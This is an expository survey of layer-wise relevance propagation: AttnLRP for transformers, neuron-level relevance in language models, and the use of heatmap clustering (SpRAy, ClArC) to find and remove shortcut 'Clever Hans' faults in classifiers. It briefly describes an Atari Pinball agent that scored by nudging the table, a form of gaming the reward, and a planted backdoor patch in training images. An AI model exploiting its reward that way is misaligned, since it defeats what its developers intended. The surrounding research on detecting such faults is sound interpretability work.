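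and tell PyTorch to ignore the second term when it computes gradients. The output stays the same but the gradient is halved, so multiplying gradient by activation gives each factor exactly half. This was about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the version of LXT they tested. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) goes a step further from the toolbox's design. It applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that the framework records, so nobody has to write rules for each type of model.

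### How well AttnLRP works

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP with a version of pixel flipping for tokens. They replaced tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves. When Llama 2 predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85, and the best method outside the LRP family 9.79. On an image transformer, however, most of the improvement came from the gamma rule, which raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP with the same rule reached 6.19.

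Arras and colleagues tested relevance scores against grammar. In about 29,000 samples of real text, they checked whether a verb's subject was among the two tokens most relevant to a model's preference for the verb's singular or plural form. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), by You, Zeng and colleagues, who have no connection to the Berlin groups, instead removed one token at a time from film reviews in the SST and IMDB datasets and correlated the change in the prediction with the token's relevance.

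| Test | Model | AttnLRP | Constant attention weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant token lies in the answer | Mixtral 8x7b | 0.96 | 0.50 | Achtibat and colleagues |
| Subject among top two tokens | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.88 | 0.69 | Arras and colleagues |
| Subject among top two tokens | BERT (base) | 0.78 | 0.69 | Arras and colleagues |
| Subject among top two tokens | GPT-2 (small) | 0.71 | 0.74 | Arras and colleagues |
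| Correlation with removal, SST | BERT (base) | 0.22 | 0.52 | You and colleagues |
| Correlation with removal, IMDB | BERT (base) | 0.25 | 0.26 | You and colleagues |

AttnLRP's advantage depends on both the model and the test. On GPT-2, the rival method ALTI-Logit beat both versions of LRP with a score of 0.87, and Arras and colleagues say they don't yet understand why. On BERT, even the size of the plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP. The grammar test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb form uses the subject to do so, which is plausible but is part of what an explanation is supposed to show.

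Judging attributions by the effect of removing inputs also has a problem. You et al. give the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4. Setting any one of them to zero reduces the product by 24, so the three effects add up to 72, and no method that divides 24 into shares can match them in size. On SST, their own token-removal curves also put AttnLRP slightly ahead of CP-LRP (0.83 against 0.79), contrary to the correlations.

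The same example supports a stronger objection. If a network computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, halving the relevance at each multiplication gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. The two networks compute the same function but get different explanations. You et al. confirmed this with two small attention networks that had the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. The AttnLRP relevances for the two had a correlation of just 0.79. These networks had no softmax, which prevents this particular reordering in a standard transformer, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown. Treating the three-way product as one operation would give each input 8. You et al. suggest a similar remedy, in which LRP would treat larger blocks of an attention layer as a unit, but they haven't tested it.

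Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, object that all of these methods ignore word order. A transformer gets the position of each token from extra numbers, which some models add to the token's vector at the input. If the token contributes 3 to an entry of that sum and the position contributes 1, a quarter of the relevance at that entry belongs to the position, and existing methods drop it. Bakish and colleagues give positions their own share and report clearly better results than AttnLRP on text and images. They argue for this partly on the grounds of conservation, but their final score for a token adds up only the positive relevances, so the scores no longer sum to the prediction either.

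### Relevance inside language models

Much of the newer work uses the relevances of neurons inside the model instead of the heatmap. Achtibat and colleagues gave a small language model, Phi-1.5, the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", and it continued with "Arctic". Using AttnLRP, they identified a neuron that responded to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model's continuation placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that the neurons influence the output, but the demonstration covers only a few hand-picked cases.

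*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more systematically. Researchers often use activation patching to find which parts of a model are behind a behaviour. They copy one component's activation from a run on a second prompt and record how the output changes. This is slow because every component needs its own run, so a common shortcut estimates all the effects at once from gradients. *RelP* replaced the gradients with coefficients from LRP. The test used 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to work out who was given an object. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the estimates and the actual patching results rose from 0.006 to 0.956.

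The gain is impressive, but it was smaller for attention layers, and the models had at most 7 billion parameters. It also isn't evidence for AttnLRP's treatment of attention, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues held the attention weights constant, as in CP-LRP. *CRANE* (2026) also uses LRP, to look for neurons that serve particular languages in multilingual models. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules while a model generates its answer, to reduce false statements.

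## How heatmaps became a way to find faults in models

The first experiments with LRP suggested that a heatmap could reveal a problem with a model. Bach and colleagues explained Bag of Words classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in 20 classes. Blue sky seemed to count towards "airplane", while the tail of the plane consistently counted against it. In a heatmap for "cat", patches of wood and plaster that resembled fur also had positive relevance. Participants in the PASCAL VOC workshops had already suspected that classifiers used the sky. The heatmaps supported this suspicion, but Bach and colleagues printed only a few examples and mentioned others without showing them.

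A strange heatmap is evidence against a model only if the heatmap describes the model correctly. Bach and colleagues first checked their heatmaps on a task where they knew the right answer, training a classifier to recognize images that contained a polygon, with circles as distractors. The heatmaps assigned positive relevance to polygons, slightly negative relevance to circles and almost none to the background, although the training labels didn't say where the shapes were.

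Lapuschkin and his co-authors introduced pixel flipping for handwritten digits. The method alters pixels in the order a heatmap ranks them and measures how fast the prediction falls. They used a network that had reached 99.2 percent accuracy on the MNIST dataset. Pixel values ranged from −1 (white) to 1 (black), so multiplying a pixel by −1 flipped it. Over 983 fours and 1,011 threes, the average prediction for the right digit fell sharply when the pixels with the highest relevance were flipped first, and slowly when the flipping started with pixels whose relevance was near zero.

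Some of the most relevant pixels were blank, such as those in the gap at the top of a 4, which are evidence for "4" because closing the gap would make a 9. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. Bach and colleagues also flipped the pixels that counted most against a wrong class. The network then classified threes as eights at some stages, but fours became "a noisy blob on top of a stick" and only moderately more like nines.

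The authors concede that digits mildly favour their method. A classifier can learn digits well, and its criteria are probably closer to human ones than they are for photographs. Flipping is also harder to define for photographs, since a grey patch hides a flower but not a grey road. A good result is also not evidence that the model is good. If a classifier relies on the sky, an accurate heatmap ranks the sky first, and removing the sky weakens the prediction.

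### The horse and the copyright tag

A comparison of two classifiers revealed the best-known fault. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), on which Lapuschkin is the first author, extended LRP to Fisher vector classifiers, a refinement of the Bag of Words model. A Fisher vector records how far an image's local features deviate from typical patterns and how much they vary, instead of only counting matches.

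Lapuschkin and his colleagues trained the Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007 and adapted Caffe's reference neural network to the 2012 edition. They tested both on the 2007 test images. The scores below are average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images that contain an object above those that don't.

| Class | Fisher vector | Neural network | Main relevance, Fisher vector | Main relevance, neural network |
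|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | copyright tag | horse and rider |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | water | boat |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | wool texture | outline of the sheep |
| All 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% | | |

The Fisher vector classifier and the neural network scored about equally well at recognizing horses. But the Fisher vector heatmap for a horse photograph put nearly all its relevance on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner, and the average heatmap for the class was bright in the same corner. Removing the tag changed the Fisher vector heatmap completely but hardly affected the network's. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues later reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019) that about a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. They also pasted one onto a photograph of a Ferrari, which changed the classifier's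 output from "car" to "horse".

The test score couldn't expose the model's reliance on the tags because the test images came from the same collection and had the same tags. Apparently nobody had noticed the pattern in the dataset's 9,963 images.

To measure reliance on context more generally, Bach and colleagues used the rectangles that PASCAL VOC supplies around each object. They divided the average relevance per pixel outside the rectangle, $\bar R_{\text{out}}$, by the average inside it, $\bar R_{\text{in}}$:

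$$\mu = \bar R_{\text{out}} \,/\, \bar R_{\text{in}}$$

A high $\mu$ means that much of the evidence comes from the surroundings. It was generally higher for the Fisher vector classifier, especially for boats, aeroplanes and indoor objects such as chairs and sofas. The measure is rough, since a rectangle around a plane at take-off also contains a lot of sky. It also treats everything inside the rectangle as the object, so a classifier that recognizes sheep by their wool gets a low $\mu$.

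Lapuschkin and his colleagues tested several relevance rules for Fisher vectors by replacing image regions in order of relevance. The epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 100$ produced the best heatmaps, even though it doesn't conserve total relevance as the conservation principle requires.

### Clustering heatmaps with SpRAy

Lapuschkin and his co-authors named such faults after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. In 1907 an investigation found that Hans was reading the questioner's body language. A Clever Hans predictor likewise gives right answers for a wrong reason. Other researchers call this a shortcut, as the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes.

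The horse case depended on someone looking at the right heatmaps. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the 2019 paper, sorts the heatmaps of a whole class so that a person has to look at only a few groups. It computes an LRP heatmap for every image in the class and shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size. It then measures how similar they are and applies spectral clustering, which treats them as points in a network with stronger links between more similar ones.

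With the similarities in a matrix $A$ and their row sums on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, a common form of spectral clustering computes the eigenvalues of

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

If the heatmaps form $k$ groups with no links between them, exactly $k$ eigenvalues are zero. Suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and a single weak link of 0.1 between the pairs. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.09, 1.91 and 2. The large jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, indicates two groups. SpRAy uses such gaps to pick out classes with clearly separate strategies, and a person then inspects the clusters. An optional last step, t-SNE, draws the heatmaps as points on a plane.

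For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy separated four strategies for "horse":

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in upright images
- hurdles and other riding equipment
- a source tag in wide images

The tag appears in two clusters because its position in the shrunken heatmap depends on the image's shape. SpRAy grouped the heatmaps automatically, but a person had to recognize what each group had in common, so the paper's claim that SpRAy finds these strategies "without any human interaction" is true only of the grouping.

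SpRAy also revealed a fault that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The neural network accepts only square images, so the software padded the others at the edges. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as evidence. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. In the 2015 comparison, "aeroplane" had been among the classes for which the network seemed to use the least context.

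Inspecting single images or class averages would miss such a fault, because a little relevance along one edge looks like noise in a single heatmap, and an average dilutes a strategy that the model uses for only some images. A cluster of heatmaps shows that the same odd pattern recurs. Clustering the photographs themselves would instead group them by appearance, whether or not the model used the features they share. But SpRAy can miss a fault that affects every image in a class equally, because the affected images don't form a separate group.

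The paper also applies LRP to networks that play Atari games. In Pinball, the heatmaps of a high-scoring network did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to move the ball over a scoring switch repeatedly by nudging the table, which would end the turn on a real machine. Whether this strategy is a fault depends on what the developer wanted, since it earned the points the network was trained to earn. In Breakout, relevance moved during training from the ball to the paddle and then to the corners, where the network had learned to dig tunnels.

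### Removing a fault

Anders, Weber and colleagues, with Lapuschkin as last author, went on to correct the models in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). They first extended SpRAy to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, too many to compare their eigenvalues by hand. Their version scores how cleanly each class's heatmaps separate into clusters and ranks the classes by that score. High-ranking classes often had a real artifact, such as a watermark on cartons or mannequin heads in photographs of stoles, but a low score did not guarantee that a class was free of artifacts.

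The best-separated clusters didn't always reveal a fault. For "swimming trunks", the top two consisted of good examples. The third contained bare male torsos, which often appear with swimming trunks but shouldn't count as evidence for them.

The authors also tested whether a simpler statistical method would work. They trained a network on a dataset after adding a small grey patch to a quarter of its aeroplane images. An existing method that looks for outliers in the network's activations did hardly better than chance at finding the altered images. It worked perfectly when they used the patch as a backdoor, by adding it to images of other classes and relabelling those as aeroplanes. Backdoor images stand out because only the patch supports their label, whereas images with a Clever Hans artifact also show a real aeroplane.

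Once a person has confirmed an artifact, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) can be used to remove its influence. One of its two methods, A-ClArC, adds the artifact to images from other classes and continues training. The artifact then no longer predicts any one class, so the model has to use something else.

The second, P-ClArC, changes the network without retraining. It trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with and without the artifact in one layer. This gives a direction $v$ of length 1 that stands for the artifact. A new step in the network then replaces every activation vector $x$ with

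$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)x + vv^\top z$$

where $z$ is the average activation vector of clean images. If $v = (1, 0)$ and $z = (1, 4)$, the activations $(5, 3)$ become $(1, 3)$. The part along $v$ takes its usual clean value and the rest stays the same. This is much cheaper than retraining, but the model can't learn better features to replace the one it lost.

A-ClArC produced its clearest improvement on MNIST. Anders and colleagues coloured 20 percent of the images of one digit and trained a network, then repeated this for each digit. All the networks scored about 99 percent on test images with the same mixture of colours. When every test image was coloured, the accuracy of some networks fell to about 10 percent because they classified by colour alone. After A-ClArC, all of them scored nearly as well on the coloured images as on the normal ones.

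Results on ImageNet were more mixed. When every test image had a jigsaw pattern, accuracy was still very low after ordinary further training but reached about 50 percent with A-ClArC. A-ClArC made almost no difference for a watermark on garbage trucks, apparently because the network hadn't relied on the watermark much.

The medical example matters more in practice. In ISIC 2019, a collection of skin images, colourful plasters appear only next to harmless moles, so a classifier could mistake a cancer beside a plaster for a harmless mole. The network tested had an accuracy of 82.15 percent on the test set. Adding the direction representing plasters to its activations in one layer reduced the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11, and P-ClArC restored it to about 0.96.

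That recovery is less impressive than it looks because the test adds the same direction that P-ClArC removes, which almost guarantees some recovery. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers alone aren't sufficient, so they also show heatmaps in which relevance moves from the plasters to the moles. These heatmaps support their interpretation, but they rely on LRP again. A more direct test would put plasters next to cancers and count the model's errors.

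On Adience, a collection of faces, a network with 94.02 percent accuracy used shirt collars as evidence for "male". The table shows what P-ClArC changed when the authors applied it to a late layer:

| Class | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| Female | 3.1% | 0.9% |

Overall accuracy fell because the network had been right far more often than wrong. The drop isn't a failure in itself, since using collars improves accuracy on a test set with the same bias. But the correction also suppressed other features, such as uncovered ears, and sometimes treated long hair or a pearl necklace as a collar. The direction was derived from male faces only, and it worked less well on female ones.

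### From where to what

A heatmap shows which pixels a model used, but not what it recognized there. Relevance on a bird's head could be due to the colour or shape of the eye. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Their method, CRP, splits a heatmap by the neurons that the relevance passes through. Lapuschkin is again the last author.

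CRP runs LRP down to a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one neuron or group of neurons, sets the rest to zero and continues to the pixels. In the small network used earlier to illustrate the rules, keeping only $h_1$ gives the two inputs relevances of 2 and 2, and keeping only $h_2$ gives 6 and −4. The ordinary relevances, 8 and −2, are the sums of these, so they do not show that the second input supports the prediction through $h_1$ and opposes it through $h_2$.

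To find out what a neuron stands for, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which it had the most relevance. Earlier methods collected the images that activated it most, but a neuron can be highly active without affecting the prediction.

They applied this to an ImageNet photograph of a safe with a watermark across the middle. The relevant neurons for that region responded to white strokes in lettering. Switching off the 20 most relevant ones changed the confidence of the prediction, but the network still recognized the safe, so the watermark contributed to the prediction but wasn't essential. They also searched for other classes that used these filters and found that one filter was relevant for whistles, mops, screws and can openers, whose images had similar watermarks, some of them hard to see.

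The same filter helped detect a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, which an ordinary heatmap of the safe couldn't have shown. Deleting the filter would also damage correct predictions, which is a good reason to correct one class at a time.

CRP still requires a person to look at example images for each neuron. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) automated much of that work in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Lapuschkin is the sixth of seven authors and a corresponding author with Samek. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and uses CRP to crop them to the relevant part. It passes the crops to CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in one space, and averages the resulting vectors. About 30 images per neuron were enough for a stable average on ImageNet.

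A user can then search the neurons with text. For example, neurons whose vectors are similar to the vector for "watermark" probably respond to watermarks. For an audit, the user lists concepts the model should use and concepts it shouldn't, and SemanticLens compares every neuron with both lists. Dreyer and colleagues apply this to melanoma classification, where doctors look for features such as asymmetry and an irregular border.

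Neurons that match neither list are perhaps the most useful output, since they may point to a fault that nobody thought of. But the quality of the labels depends on how well CLIP represents the subject, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated things gets an average that may describe none of them. CRP also wasn't available for image transformers, so the researchers used an approximation there.

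### Can a heatmap reveal an unknown fault?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) challenged this research most directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artifacts in training data so that they knew which models relied on the artifacts, then tested whether explanations would reveal this reliance to a user who didn't know what to look for. The three kinds of explanation they tested included feature attribution, the family to which LRP belongs. All were ineffective, especially for artifacts that aren't plainly visible, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods could also suggest that a model relied on an artifact when it didn't.

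Background blur is hard to identify with any heatmap, because the background has high relevance whether the model uses the blur or the scenery. A copyright tag is much easier to identify, because it is small and has nothing to do with what a horse looks like. The Berlin group's successes mostly involve artifacts of this easier type.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) rates some methods more favorably. It compares the explanations of models that rely on a spurious signal with those of models that don't. A difference shows that the explanations contain information about the fault, but someone debugging a single model usually has no clean model to compare it with.

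SpRAy's discovery of the aeroplane padding is the best evidence on the other side, since the researchers weren't looking for that fault. But it is one success on real data, and there is no count of the faults SpRAy missed. On the coloured digits, where missed faults can be counted, SpRAy found most of the artifacts but not all. The network often misclassified coloured images as eights, yet the heatmaps for that digit showed no sign of a separate strategy.

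Achtibat and colleagues trained one network to rely on a black border around the image and another not to, then asked people whether the border had affected a prediction. Guessing would give 50 percent in both columns.

| Explanation | Correctly said yes | Correctly said no |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

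CRP was clearly better than the other methods, which included ordinary LRP heatmaps. But the participants knew about the border in advance, so the study doesn't address Adebayo and colleagues' point about unknown faults, which it leaves to future work. It partly confirms the problem of false alarms, because even with CRP, people wrongly blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no effect. Their confidence didn't help to identify the mistakes either, since users of Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77 percent, and did the worst.

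False alarms are easier to deal with than missed faults. A developer can test a suspected feature by changing it and seeing whether the prediction changes, as Lapuschkin and his co-authors did with the source tag and the padding, but can't do this for a fault that nobody has noticed.
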